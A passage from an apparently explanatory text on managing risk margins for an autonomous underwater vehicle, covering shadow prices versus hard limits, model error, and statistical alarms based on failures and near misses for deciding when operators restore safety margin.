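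If the likely cost of a failure could be above or below the shadow price, the limit still protects against setting the price too low. Designers can therefore use the limit to rule out unacceptable plans and the price to decide whether the remaining margin is worth using.

Model error also affects this comparison. If fast steps actually fail 2% of the time rather than 1%, each one adds about twice as much risk, and the break-even cost of a failure falls to about 53 units. At a cost of 80 units, going fast is worthwhile at the 1% rate but not at the 2% rate, so the designer should run more tests to find out which rate is correct before using the margin.

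### When to return margin

Operators who use spare margin need to know when to restore it, but mission failures are usually too rare to provide early warning. Suppose an operator stops using fast steps if nine or more of 100 missions with the four-step plan fail. If the true risk is 4.5%, this rule raises a false alarm about 4% of the time. If the true risk is 8.3%, it detects the problem only 45% of the time, and an average of about eight missions fail before the 100 are complete.

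Near misses can reveal the same problem sooner. Suppose 10% of fast steps bring the vehicle within a metre of the seabed when the failure rate is 1%, and 20% do so when the rate is 2%. An alarm that triggers at 16 near misses in 100 fast steps also has a false-alarm rate of about 4%, but it detects the higher rate 87% of the time after 25 missions. This works only if near misses become more common as failures do, which the designer should check in testing. A sudden hardware fault, for example, may cause a failure without any near misses.

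The operator should also compare predicted risks with measured ones, record how severe each failure is, and watch for conditions the tests didn't cover. A software update or a new sensor calls for more careful behaviour even before any failure occurs, because it may invalidate the old risk estimates. A fault that other vehicles might share is a reason to restore safety margin across the whole fleet. The agent also needs a safer plan that it can still follow from its current state, because slowing down or turning back may be dangerous partway through a manoeuvre.

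A run of missions without a failure is weak evidence for taking more risk. An agent with an 8.3% risk of failure per mission completes ten missions in a row without a failure 42% of the time, and 30 missions 7% of the time. After withdrawing fast steps, the operator should bring them back only if new tests under current conditions support it, since the earlier tests produced the estimate that is now in doubt.
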